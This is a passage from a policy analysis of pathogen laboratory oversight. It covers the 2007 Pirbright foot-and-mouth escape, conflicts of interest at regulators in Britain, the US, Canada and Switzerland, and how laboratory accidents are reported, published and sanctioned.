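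On 3 August 2007 officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle nearby. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but both the institute, which used small amounts, and Merial, which grew 12,000 litres, had been working with it in July. Investigators could not tell from genetic sequencing which of them was the source, because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the institute's at six.

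Brian Spratt, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, led the first review, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007). He judged that the virus most likely escaped through leaking drains. Merial disinfected its liquid waste with citric acid, then pumped it to a treatment plant it shared with the institute, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Merial's site director told the reviewers that live virus very probably entered the pipe to the plant. He thought that up to 10% of the virus from each batch might stay in the waste. Even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of that, the two batches grown in July would have sent about a billion infectious units into the drains, so the pipe had to be as secure as the laboratory.

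A survey after the outbreak found misaligned joints, corrosion, roots growing into the pipes and a manhole that could overflow. Exceptionally heavy rain on 20 July may have brought virus to the surface. Builders were working on the site at the time, and lorries carried uncovered soil from it along the lane that the first farmer used to reach his cattle. This account is plausible, but investigators had no direct evidence of virus in the soil, and Spratt warned that the cause might never be established.

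The institute, Merial, Defra and the research council knew about the state of the pipes and had been writing to one another about replacing them since 2003. The institute's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get somebody to agree to pay. The parties disagreed about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and plans to redevelop the site complicated the decision. Spratt thought that nearly fifty years without an outbreak on nearby farms might have made people complacent.

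Early estimates put the cost of the outbreak at more than £100 million. That was much less than the 2001 epidemic, which did not come from a laboratory and cost about £8 billion, but far more than a new drain would have cost.

### One department as customer and inspector

Spratt reported that Defra paid for about 65% of the institute's work. He called this a potential conflict of interest and recommended a review of the regulatory system. He said the review could consider handing oversight to a body at arm's length from government departments.

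Sir Bill Callaghan led that second review, which found an actual conflict of interest, not just a potential one. *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) found that the conflict went beyond research contracts. Defra relied on the institute in any emergency involving foreign animal diseases. It had committed £67 million to the £121 million redevelopment of the site, and its chief veterinary officer sat on the institute's governing body, though in a personal capacity. Callaghan did not question the integrity of individual officials, but he objected that Defra had a compelling interest in keeping the institute open whatever problems arose with its licence.

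Defra's handling of the licence is consistent with that. The department had concerns about biosecurity at the institute, but it issued new licences for shorter periods than the usual five years rather than withdrawing the existing one.

The correspondence about the drains is more ambiguous. In August 2004 Defra wrote to Merial that its treated waste might still be contaminated and needed full containment until it reached the final treatment plant, so Defra knew of the hazard three years before the escape. But when Merial asked Defra for its views on plans to replace part of the drainage, an official replied that the specification was outside his competence. He may have been protecting a valued supplier, or he may simply have lacked the expertise.

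### How much the conflict explains

Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator with all the necessary technical knowledge would at least have responded to Merial's letters by checking that the drains were working and considering regulatory action. This is a reasonable inference, but it changes both independence and expertise. Defra might have demanded a survey if it had had good engineers, and an independent regulator without them might have sent the same reply that Defra did.

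There is strong evidence that Defra lacked the means to do the job. One senior vet inspected the ten English laboratories licensed for the most dangerous animal pathogens, using less than half of his working time. He told Callaghan's team that the work had been short of resources for years. Inspectors received little training and learned on the job. The law did not require laboratories to assess their own risks, so inspections tended to follow a checklist. Defra's only sanction was to withdraw the licence. Local councils were responsible for prosecutions, and Callaghan knew of no case in which one had prosecuted a laboratory for breaching its licence. Regulators with a single drastic sanction often hesitate to use it, even when they have no stake in the outcome.

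Callaghan also had something of an interest in the outcome. Until September 2007 he had chaired the Health and Safety Commission, the body above the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and his review team, which included the head of HSE's biological agents unit, recommended giving the work to HSE. The team's reasons were sound, and Defra also had an official on the team and supplied the secretariat. But a review about conflicts of interest would have been more persuasive from somebody with no history at either organisation.

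Parliament's inquiry agreed with Callaghan. *The regulatory framework*, published by the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee in June 2008, concluded that the regulator's failings appeared to have contributed to the outbreak. Defra rejected this. Its assistant chief veterinary officer, Nick Coulson, accepted that regulation could improve, but told the committee that biosecurity was the responsibility of the site's managers.

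Coulson had a point, since Merial released the waste, the institute ran the treatment plant, and neither kept the pipe in good order. The two safety officers hardly communicated, and the institute's officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in the drain. Merial's site director was also its lead biological safety officer, so the company had its own conflict of interest. Better inspection might not have fixed all of these problems. In November 2007, two months after HSE and Defra issued a joint safety alert, virus from Merial got into the site's drainage again.

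Old pipes and an unpaid bill explain most of the escape. The conflict of interest bears on the narrower question of why Defra, the one body that could have stopped the work until the pipes were repaired, did not do so. Stopping it would have disrupted Defra's own research and the laboratory it needed in an emergency. The conflict probably did more harm through neglect than through favouritism. Callaghan described Defra's inspection work as a small task attached to a large organisation with other goals, and such tasks tend to be short of money and staff. If so, the conflict and the shortage of resources were partly the same problem, though nobody can say how much of the shortage would have remained if another body had been the regulator.

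### What changed when inspection moved

Callaghan considered four possible successors. He ruled out three as too close to Defra because they were its own agencies, and one of them was also a laboratory that worked with animal pathogens. That left HSE, which already regulated work with human pathogens and genetically modified organisms. Its biological agents unit had 26 staff, including 15 specialist inspectors, and cost about £1.5 million a year.

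HSE took over inspection and enforcement on 28 April 2008. Its inspectors could now order a laboratory to correct a fault by a deadline, or to stop work at once, without taking away its licence. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* (2008) put the previous cost of inspections in England at £30,000 a year, or about £800 for each of the 37 licensed laboratories, and HSE's expected spending at £110,000 for April to December 2008 alone. The change brought independence, more money and stronger powers at the same time, so any improvement that followed could have come from any of them.

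When HSE took over the animal pathogen rules, it lacked the veterinary knowledge it needed to run them, according to the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *The HSE as a regulator*. It had begun recruiting, and in the meantime it could consult expert committees and Defra. The job was manageable because HSE already inspected nearly all the laboratories concerned under other rules, and fewer than ten were new to it.

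The separation was also less complete than Callaghan had intended. Defra and the Scottish and Welsh governments kept issuing the licences, so in England the customer, Defra, still decided who could hold the virus, while HSE checked how holders handled it. Defra described this as a temporary measure until a single legal framework for human and animal pathogens was ready at the end of 2008.

The framework was never introduced, for the legal and constitutional reasons described earlier. The government and the devolved administrations settled for what HSE calls non-legislative approaches, with revised arrangements from April 2015. The law therefore still requires a licence for animal pathogens. Callaghan had wanted to abolish that requirement because he feared laboratories would take a licence as a sign that the regulator had accepted responsibility for their safety. But the transfer of inspection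 did not depend on the larger reform, and it happened within nine months of the outbreak, which is fast for government.

### Two American agencies that inspect each other

CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). Both agencies own registered laboratories, which is why GAO faulted the program's independence in 2017.

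By then both agencies had partly separated inspectors from laboratory managers, generally after outside criticism. In 2003 CDC moved its half of the program into an office that had no registered laboratories. APHIS began its changes only in 2013. Until then, its inspectors had reported to a director whose division included laboratories they inspected.

The main safeguard was to have each agency lead inspections of the other's laboratories. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. An amendment in March 2015 gave CDC the lead at all agriculture department laboratories. APHIS then led at least three inspections of such laboratories before the end of the year, including one at a laboratory of its own. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. This looks more like carelessness than a cover-up, but the two agencies had no process for detecting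 violations of their agreement.

Even when the agencies followed the rule, the separation was partial. CDC's inspectors still helped inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases than their APHIS colleagues.

GAO also found that the program suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. No federal laboratory had paid a civil fine. The health department's inspector general had decided against fining them, partly because the government would only be paying itself. One in ten may be a fair share, depending on how many registered laboratories are federal. More troubling, the program had referred various laboratories to the inspector general for failing to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer the health department's own laboratories over two such incidents in 2014.

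Officials and many laboratory representatives defended the arrangement. Inspectors who meet an unfamiliar technique can ask a CDC or APHIS scientist about it, and the program can get extra money and administrative help from its parent agencies. CDC officials said that being part of the agency's emergency-response office had helped them act quickly when the Defense Department's anthrax shipments came to light in 2015. But program officials also said that they limited how much they relied on the agencies' scientists, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, so they gave up some of the expertise that was supposed to justify the structure.

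Independence has its limits too. Neither CDC nor APHIS owned the laboratory that sent out the anthrax, and the program still missed the mistake.

### Eleven recommendations, no separation

In its five recommendations on independence, GAO asked the two agencies to document who reported to whom, make sure they followed their inspection agreement, and regularly assess whether the structure was causing problems. It did not ask Congress to move the program.

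The agencies carried out these GAO recommendations. In December 2017 they adopted a joint procedure under which each leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and the two directors began checking the schedule at meetings every two weeks. An outside reviewer finished assessing the program's structure in March 2019 and made eight recommendations for greater independence. By September 2020 the program had changed reporting lines at APHIS, written down how it makes decisions and started a quality-assurance scheme. A senior official said that an independent board would assess the risks from then on. GAO closed its recommendations on these points along with its other six, but both halves of the program remain in agencies that own laboratories.

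One of the fixes also narrowed the original promise: the 2015 amendment covered every laboratory owned by the agriculture department, but the 2017 procedure requires CDC to lead inspections only at those owned by APHIS. One of the three inspections that had broken the rule was at a laboratory owned by the department's research service, and it would now be allowed. CDC officials had argued that agencies within a department are separate enough for one to inspect another, which may be true, although both answer to the same secretary.

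### The regulator's own laboratory in Winnipeg

The Public Health Agency of Canada runs one of the most important laboratories it licenses, the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. Its roles as regulator and operator overlap most in the highest-risk laboratories, which for a long time only the federal government ran.

Canadian officials told GAO that they were aware of the issue and tried to make sure that laboratories under the health minister followed the same rules as other laboratories. GAO's short account does not describe a formal safeguard like American cross-inspection. Swiss officials had the same problem with a laboratory in the regulator's own hierarchy and permanently transferred its inspection to another jurisdiction.

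| Regulator | Stake in the laboratories it oversees | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Defra, in England until 2008 | Paid for about 65% of the Pirbright institute's work | The integrity of its officials |
| HSE, since 2008 | Owns none of the laboratories, according to its officials | A separate agency with its own board |
| CDC and APHIS, United States | Each owns registered laboratories | Each leads inspections of the other's |
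| Public Health Agency of Canada | Runs the Winnipeg laboratory | Officials try to apply the same rules to all |
| Swiss regulator | One laboratory in its own hierarchy | Another jurisdiction inspects that laboratory |

A security case at the Winnipeg laboratory tested one part of the Canadian arrangement. The agency removed two scientists from the laboratory in July 2019 during an investigation and dismissed them in January 2021. Opposition politicians asked what had happened and whether the case was connected to a March 2019 shipment of Ebola and Henipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The agency withheld documents from a parliamentary committee, citing privacy and national security, and in June 2021 the Speaker of the House of Commons formally reprimanded the agency's president.

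The affair is only weak evidence that the agency regulates its own laboratory leniently. It concerned the conduct and outside links of staff, which an employer has to investigate no matter who inspects the laboratory, and the legal reasons for secrecy may have been genuine. It does show that an agency that regulates its own laboratory has to account for failures there while asking other laboratories to be candid about theirs. A separate regulator could at least have given Parliament an independent opinion on the laboratory's security.

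### Proposals for an independent American body

American reformers want regulators to be more separate from laboratories than cross-inspection makes them. Some biosafety specialists have proposed a national biosafety and biosecurity agency to combine oversight now shared by several parts of government. Neither this agency nor a similar proposed body, called a bioresponsibility authority, exists.

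The Risky Research Review Act would create a separate board, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Federal agencies would need its approval before funding high-risk life sciences research, whereas the review body in the July 2026 policy only advises them. The bill has not become law.

These proposals address different conflicts. The board would decide which experiments the government should fund, because NIH now both pays for research and judges whether it is too dangerous. NIH's position is close to Defra's role as a customer. But a funding board would have been little use at Pirbright, where the experiments were unobjectionable and the problem was the underground pipes. A national agency with inspectors could have dealt with the pipes, but it would be much harder to set up.

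The main objection to a new agency is that it would lose expertise by being separate from the laboratories. People who run high-containment laboratories know how those laboratories fail, and a regulator cut off from them may end up only checking paperwork. Britain's experience suggests that this loss is real but can be temporary. HSE lacked vets at first, but could hire them and consult advisory committees in the meantime. France and Germany also give their regulators access to outside expert committees, so a regulator does not have to own a laboratory to get scientific advice.

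But Britain already had an independent regulator with trained biological inspectors and needed only to widen its duties. Callaghan relied on the British regulatory principle that the government should not create a new regulator if an existing one can do the work. The United States has no obvious equivalent of HSE's biological agents unit outside CDC and APHIS. A new agency would probably have to take its first inspectors from those two, which had 62 inspector positions between them in 2017, several of them vacant.

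### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has separated promotion from regulation before, in nuclear power. Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission did both. Critics argued that the two duties fundamentally conflicted, and in 1974 Congress gave regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC now lists independence among its principles and evaluates its reactor inspections every year using measures that include its inspectors' objectivity. It also keeps at least two inspectors permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant, which no pathogen regulator discussed here does.

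The split did not change attitudes immediately. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the presidential commission that investigated found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. A biosafety agency staffed from CDC and APHIS might similarly inherit their habits.

Congress also left the government's own nuclear sites largely outside the NRC's authority. The Department of Energy continued to oversee its own facilities, and in 2008 GAO was still urging it to make that oversight more independent. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because the Atomic Energy Commission had a duty to build up a whole industry, while CDC and APHIS have a direct stake only in the laboratories they own. NIH is the closer match because its purpose is to advance medical research.

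A full split on the 1974 model therefore makes more sense for funding decisions than for laboratory inspections. For inspections, the United States could copy Switzerland and have an inspector from outside CDC and APHIS check those two agencies' laboratories. That would remove the conflict of interest, and the program's experts could continue to inspect all other laboratories. The outside inspector would still need to know enough about human and animal diseases to work without help from the agency being inspected, which the present system of cross-inspection has not achieved.

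## Who must report laboratory accidents, and who sees the reports?

Even a regulator that owns no laboratories relies on laboratories to report their own accidents. A Canadian risk group 2 laboratory may be inspected once in eight years, so the regulator is unlikely to learn of a broken tube unless someone who works there reports it. The law can require that report, and it can also determine whether anyone outside the regulator learns of it.

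### Four reporting duties

Canada has the broadest duty. Under the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Notification and Reporting Under the HPTA and HPTR* (2017), a licence holder must inform the agency without delay if it has reason to believe an incident caused, or may have caused, disease in a person. It must then send a follow-up report on what went wrong within 30 days, or within 15 if the organism is a security-sensitive agent, the class that requires personal clearance. It must also report pathogens that it loses, creates by accident or lets escape. The reports go to the surveillance system Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, which began in December 2015.

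The laboratory itself decides whether an exposure may have happened. If its managers conclude that nobody could have inhaled, swallowed or absorbed the organism, or had it enter through a cut, they need only keep an internal record. Managers could abuse this discretion, but many laboratories seem to report when in doubt. Of the 102 exposure reports the agency received in 2024, 31 turned out not to qualify as exposures.

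The American rule covers far fewer organisms, but anyone who discovers the theft, loss or release of a listed agent must notify FSAP immediately. This includes a hospital laboratory that has never registered but finds the agent in a patient's sample. A release means the agent exposed a worker or got past the first barrier, such as a safety cabinet, so a spill on the floor of an empty room counts. The animal-disease version of the regulation, as reproduced on the trade-rules site CustomsMobile, also requires a written form within seven calendar days.

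Institutions bound by the NIH Guidelines must report significant accidents and illnesses in genetic engineering research to NIH, usually within 30 days. They must report immediately if an accident clearly exposes a worker at BSL-2, or may have exposed one at BSL-3 or BSL-4. An accident with an engineered listed agent can therefore require reports to both NIH and FSAP.

Britain's general workplace-safety law, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, requires employers to notify HSE without delay of any incident that released, or could have released, a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness. They must also report any disease that a doctor attributes to a worker's exposure to a biological agent. The genetic modification rules add a separate duty to report accidents with modified organisms.

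| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Does it name the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Possible infection with a group 2–4 pathogen, or exposure to one; also loss, theft, escape or accidental production | Without delay; follow-up in 30 days, or 15 for security-sensitive agents | Public Health Agency of Canada | An annual analysis, and open data since June 2025 | Not in the annual analysis |
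| US select agents | Theft, loss or release of a listed agent | Immediately; written form in 7 days | FSAP | Annual totals | No |
| NIH Guidelines | Significant accident, illness or violation in genetic engineering research | 30 days; immediately for some exposures | NIH | No regular count; some records on request | Often, in released records |
| Britain | Actual or possible release of an agent likely to cause severe illness; work-related infection; accident with a modified organism | Without delay; for releases, a full report in 10 days | HSE | Enforcement actions, but no annual analysis like Canada's | Usually only after enforcement |

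Reporting rules differ more in which accidents they cover than in their deadlines. Suppose a hospital technician opens a culture plate on an open bench and may have breathed in *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis. A licensed Canadian hospital must report this. An American hospital does not have to tell FSAP, because the bacterium is not on FSAP's list, and NIH's rule does not apply because nobody engineered it. A British employer has to judge whether the incident meets the test of severe illness. Blacksell and colleagues' review of laboratory infections from 2000 to 2021 found eight deaths, three of them from this bacterium, more than from any other organism. It was also involved in more of Canada's 2024 incidents than any other organism.

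### Canada's figures since 2016

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024, affecting 132 people. The rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 active licences, up from 61.5 in 2023. One person had a confirmed infection with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Two others had suspected infections, one with *S. aureus* and one with tuberculosis.

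| Year | Exposure incidents | Per 1,000 licences | Confirmed infections | Suspected infections | Median days to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43 | 51.5 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2017 | 42 | 46.4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2018 | 94 | 95.4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2019 | 67 | 67.3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2020 | 40 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 45 | 43.8 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2022 | 40 | 38.2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2023 | 65 | 61.5 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 |
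| 2024 | 71 | 67.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Laboratories cited human factors as a cause in 62% of the 2024 incidents. Faulty, missing or ignored written procedures came next at 38%, followed by equipment at 34%, training at 32%, management at 28% and communication at 25%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because laboratories cited more than two causes per incident on average.

The category "human factors" is unhelpful because it covers both a technician who deliberately cuts a corner, which calls for better supervision, and one whose hand slips, which may call for a safer needle. Laboratories also assign the causes themselves, and managers may find it easier to cite a worker's mistake than their own oversight. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) checked whether laboratories had fixed the causes they named.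 Laboratories that blamed written procedures changed them in 20 of 24 cases, but those that blamed equipment did something about it in only 8 of 16.

The descriptions of what happened are more useful than the categories. Many of the 2024 exposures occurred when staff examined cultures on an open bench instead of in a safety cabinet, often without knowing that the cultures contained a dangerous organism. Staff generally wore gloves and coats, but less often masks or eye protection. Technicians made up three-quarters of the people affected, and their median laboratory experience was 8.5 years. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, found a similar pattern in nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people infected were well educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Training for beginners would therefore prevent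 only some of these accidents, and a rule about when to use the cabinet might prevent more.

### Does a higher count mean more accidents?

The Canadian rate has risen by more than three-quarters since 2022. Part of the rise is probably a return to normal after the pandemic, when laboratories did less routine work. Tran and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the 2024 rate and the 2016–2023 average of 55.5.

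Better reporting could explain some of the remaining increase. The agency had spent several years promoting the system through webinars, conferences, online courses and inspections. Laboratories took a median of five days to report in 2024, down from 16 previously. More accidents should also have caused more infections, which are harder to overlook than splashes. Confirmed infections fell from three to one, though such small numbers could easily change by chance.

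However, the total number of reports fell from 207 in 2023 to 185 in 2024, mainly because laboratories sent fewer reports of incidents without an exposure, such as lost samples. A general improvement in awareness should have increased those reports too. Exposure reports rose from 93 to 102, so laboratories may have become better at recognising exposures in particular, or they may have had more of them.

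The delay for 2024 also appears shorter than it is, because Tran's team extracted the data on 10 January 2025 and could not include 2024 accidents reported after that date. One report for 2018 arrived 2,062 days, or more than five and a half years, after the accident. The count for 2023 has already risen from 63 incidents in the first published report to 65 in the next.

American figures are stronger evidence that reporting has improved, because they cover a longer period. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year. Eleven of the 639 involved infections. FSAP received 215 reports in 2023, with one illness, and 273 in 2024, with none. Annual reports had tripled by 2024 and illness had become rarer, although the number of registered laboratories had mostly fallen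 since 2015. Laboratories may also have become safer, but it would be surprising if dangerous events had tripled while fewer people fell ill.

A regulator that wants honest reports should therefore not treat a low number of reported accidents as success. A laboratory with no reports in ten years may be very safe, or its staff may have learned not to report accidents, and the regulator cannot tell which from the number alone.

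Canada's next few counts will be even harder to interpret. The rate probably continued to rise in 2025. The agency's *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector* gives 573 mandatory exposure reports from January 2016 to September 2025. If the agency counted them the same way as in the annual analysis, about 66 came from the first nine months of 2025, equivalent to 88 a year. In March 2026, the amended Act lowered the threshold for reporting. The 2026 count may therefore jump even if laboratories are as safe as before, so comparisons with the 2024 figure need to allow for the new rule.

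### Why the national counts cannot be compared

The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine of losses and none of thefts. Of the releases, 231 involved an exposure at work. Employers provided medical checks or treatment to 945 people, and nobody became ill.

Only 83 of the 273 reports came from registered laboratories. The other 190 came mostly from places such as hospital laboratories, which handle patients' samples before identifying what is in them. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people exposed, or 93%. FSAP's inspectors do not visit these laboratories, so stricter inspection of registered ones would not protect most of the people exposed to listed agents.

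Most of the 273 reported accidents happened outside the 230 registered laboratories, so dividing the first number by the second would not give a meaningful rate. The 83 reports from registered laboratories give a rate of 361 per 1,000 registrations, five times Canada's. But Canada's figure includes only confirmed exposures, while FSAP agreed that 42 of the year's releases carried little or no risk of exposure. Registered laboratories provided medical care to 69 people in 41 cases. Counting only those 41 cases gives a rate of about 178 per 1,000, between two and three times Canada's.

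Even that comparison is weak evidence about safety, because most Canadian licences cover only risk group 2. Counting only organisms on the American list would change Canada's 2024 figures just as much. None of the organisms behind Canada's three confirmed or suspected infections is on that list, so Canada would have had no infections to report. However, the American count includes pathogens that affect only animals or plants, which Canada's system leaves out.

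Licences are also a poor unit for comparing risk, because one Canadian licence can cover every risk group 2 laboratory in a university and another a single testing room in a food factory. That may be why private companies had 11.5 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, while hospitals had 156.6 and government public health laboratories 261.9. Companies may also be safer, or less willing to report. Tran and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the agency does not know how many people work under each licence.

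The better denominator would be the number of hours people spend handling pathogens, but nobody collects it nationally. The United States comes closest, with a register of 8,902 people cleared to work with listed agents. The 69 people who received medical care amount to about eight per 1,000 cleared workers, but Canada has no matching figure for all its licence holders.

Some of Canada's raw data are also incomplete. Tran's team recorded 24 exposure incidents in universities but only 19 people affected, even though every exposure incident by definition affects at least one person. Some reports presumably left out the number of people affected.

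Britain's published figures are older and less detailed. HSE does not appear to issue an annual analysis like Canada's, so the most detailed totals come from newspapers. In 2014 the Guardian reported that high-security laboratories had notified the regulator of more than 100 accidents or near misses in five years. In 2018 it reported that HSE had investigated more than 40 mishaps at specialist laboratories between June 2015 and July 2017, or about 20 a year. The 2018 total includes only incidents serious enough to investigate, while the American and Canadian figures count every report that met the legal test, so the British figures are not evidence that Britain has fewer accidents than Canada.

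### What American law keeps secret

The US bioterrorism law of 2002 requires the health secretary to tell Congress each year how many thefts, losses and releases laboratories have reported, and a companion law on agriculture places the same duty on the agriculture secretary, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains. But the 2002 law exempts the notifications themselves from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request federal records. Federal agencies must also withhold details of a laboratory's security, as well as registration records that identify it or link it to a particular agent.

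The exemption for accident notifications, such as a report that a technician pricked her finger, is unusually broad. The agency may withhold a laboratory's identity in an inspection report only if it decides that disclosure would endanger public health or safety, but it doesn't have to make any such finding for an accident notification.

FSAP began publishing an annual report in 2016. The report contains what FSAP calls "aggregate program data", so readers can learn how many releases occurred nationwide but not whether the same few laboratories report them every year. The 2024 report concludes that none of the incidents posed a significant risk to the public. This is probably right, given that nobody fell ill, but outsiders cannot check it.

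Records requests have made public some accident totals that Congress had already received. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, obtained the report to Congress for 2018. According to the group's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, the report recorded 193 releases and eight losses, none of which the FBI considered criminal. An older CDC report, also obtained by request, described 46 possible releases, five of them confirmed because seven laboratory workers fell ill. Two of the five involved a poultry virus that gave people an eye infection.

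Journalists learned more from universities, because the 2002 exemption binds federal agencies, while state universities must answer records requests under state law. In 2015 USA Today identified more than 200 high-containment laboratories across the country and reported hundreds of accidents and safety violations. In 2020 ProPublica obtained records showing that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had reported 28 incidents with genetically engineered organisms to NIH in about five and a half years, six of them involving laboratory-made coronaviruses. The university withheld important details, including the names of some viruses.

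These reports covered individual laboratories, so local residents could learn about the ones near them, which they could not do from a national total. Coverage was uneven because private institutions have no duty to answer state records requests, and a university that answers fully will attract more headlines than one that delays.

### Security against public accountability

The security argument for secrecy is that an accident report could show a thief which laboratory and room hold the pathogen, when staff handle it and which safeguards have failed. Laboratories might also report less candidly if every report went straight to the press.

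These arguments apply to some information more than others. A thief could use the location of a freezer or the gaps in an alarm system, but not the fact that a glove tore. Many laboratories' identities are already public, since scientists publish papers on the organisms they study and universities advertise their high-containment buildings. Secrecy also does little against insiders. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was an Army scientist who worked with the bacteria.

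FSAP's own figures suggest that attempted theft is rare, though they can't show whether secrecy is the reason. Of the 14 security matters it passed to the FBI in 2024, nine were losses. In one of these, the laboratory later recovered the missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. The other five matters included a trespasser who never entered a registered room and a suspicious email.

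The strongest objection to disclosure is that removing names may not hide which laboratory had the accident. Only eight American registrants had approval for BSL-4 work in 2024, and Canada had two risk group 4 licences. Anyone in the field could identify the site from a detailed account of an accident in an airtight suit laboratory. For these laboratories, a regulator might have to delay publication until the fault was fixed, or leave out the name of the organism.

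Canada shows that a regulator can publish detailed accident data without helping someone steal pathogens. Its annual analysis gives the type of work, the sector, the organism, the causes and the experience of the people affected. Since June 2025 the government has also released the underlying reports, including initial notifications and follow-ups, as open data in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure, non-exposure and other reporting data from licensed facilities in Canada* (2025). Researchers anywhere can now look for patterns that the agency missed.

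Canada does not tell residents which laboratory had an accident, so its system is more useful to biosafety officers who want to avoid the same mistake than to residents who want to know whether a nearby laboratory is safe. The United States currently gives residents less information than Canada does, although its law would allow more. Congress barred agencies from releasing accident notifications, but not from publishing a fuller national analysis of what causes the accidents.

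### Accidents missing from every count

The best global evidence is still the review by Blacksell and colleagues, which Chatham House (2023) describes as the first to examine all publicly available information on human and animal laboratory accidents. It counted 16 escapes, of which twelve involved risk group 3 organisms, three involved group 2 and one involved group 4. Because the review could include only published cases, the team called for a formal global reporting system.

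*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviewed earlier lists of accidents and found that they were all incomplete too, partly because the case studies behind them depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. A list also goes out of date when old accidents come to light.

Official counts miss some laboratory accidents, and it is nearly impossible to say how many. In 2016 GAO examined cases in which laboratories thought they had killed a pathogen and had not. FSAP knew of ten from 2003 to 2015. GAO found 11 more, so the programme had missed over half of the known cases, mainly because its reporting form had no question about failed inactivation and officials could not search for it. GAO recommended changing the form and said that the true total was still unknown.

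Canada's legal duty to report also excludes accidents with risk group 1 organisms, in laboratories exempt from licensing, or with samples that staff have not yet cultured or processed, such as a tube of a patient's blood. Since November 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada has invited voluntary reports of these accidents. Its *Voluntary Incident Reporting* records 213 incidents, including 139 exposure reports that affected 306 people. The headline rate therefore leaves out infections from raw blood, though they can make a nurse or technician as ill as infections from a culture. The voluntary reports must also cover only a fraction of these accidents, because nobody has to send them.

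Fear of blame may keep people from reporting accidents, and Canada has tried to reduce that fear by law. Section 16 of the Act prevents prosecutors from using an accident report against the person who made it, with one exception. The regulator goes further in its summary of the *2024 Annual Surveillance Report on Exposure Incidents*, promising that reporting an incident will not trigger enforcement action but warning that failing to report one may.

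The American program makes no such general promise, but it rarely penalises laboratories that report. In 2024 registered laboratories filed 83 reports of releases, and FSAP referred only one laboratory for possible penalties, because of problems with its inventory and records. A laboratory manager deciding whether to report probably pays as much attention to how the program has treated past reports as to the text of the law.

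Nobody appears to have measured how much legal protection increases reporting. Canada has no accident figures from before the Act for comparison. The shorter delays and rising count since 2016 could reflect growing trust in the system, but they could also reflect better online forms and repeated reminders.

Canada's protection also leaves out the workers who have the accidents, who are the people most likely to hesitate to report them. A technician who pricks her finger usually tells her supervisor, not the government, and Section 16 does not stop her employer from blaming her or giving her less interesting work. The biosafety professionals at the Arizona meeting described similar pressures.

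American laboratory staff can report concerns confidentially to the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments without going through their employer. The two offices have received at most five such reports a year since 2015, although nearly 9,000 people are cleared to handle listed agents.

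## What happens to laboratories that break the rules?

Most laboratories that break a pathogen rule get a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) carried out 196 inspections, put one laboratory on a corrective plan, referred one for a possible fine and suspended none. These low numbers could mean that laboratories obey the rules, or that regulators miss or forgive many breaches. The cases that did end in sanctions help show which explanation is right, particularly when it is clear who found the breach.

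### From a warning to a prison sentence

The milder measures of the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) depend on the laboratory's cooperation. After an inspection, the laboratory receives a report and must show that it has corrected each fault. According to GAO, CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to send these reports in 2016 and missed its 30-day target in 27% of cases. In 2025, 88% of FSAP's 164 reports met the target. Inspectors immediately raise anything that endangers safety or security.

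If the faults are serious or keep recurring, but nobody is in imminent danger, the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) can offer the laboratory a corrective action plan. According to FSAP's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, it makes the offer in a letter that gives the laboratory an "opportunity to show cause". The laboratory writes the plan itself, sets target dates and reports its progress. If it declines, it normally has 30 days to fix the faults before it risks losing its registration. Plans can last for years. One of the two laboratories on a plan in 2024 had started in 2020.

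The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) suspends a laboratory's registration when a breach endangers health or safety, and it can limit the suspension to the part of the laboratory where the problem lies. On 11 March 2021, it ordered a laboratory, whose name officials have redacted, to stop all work with listed agents immediately and store them securely (FSAP, *Suspension of Registration*, 2021). FSAP reserves revocation for the worst cases, such as a laboratory that is unwilling or unable to comply.

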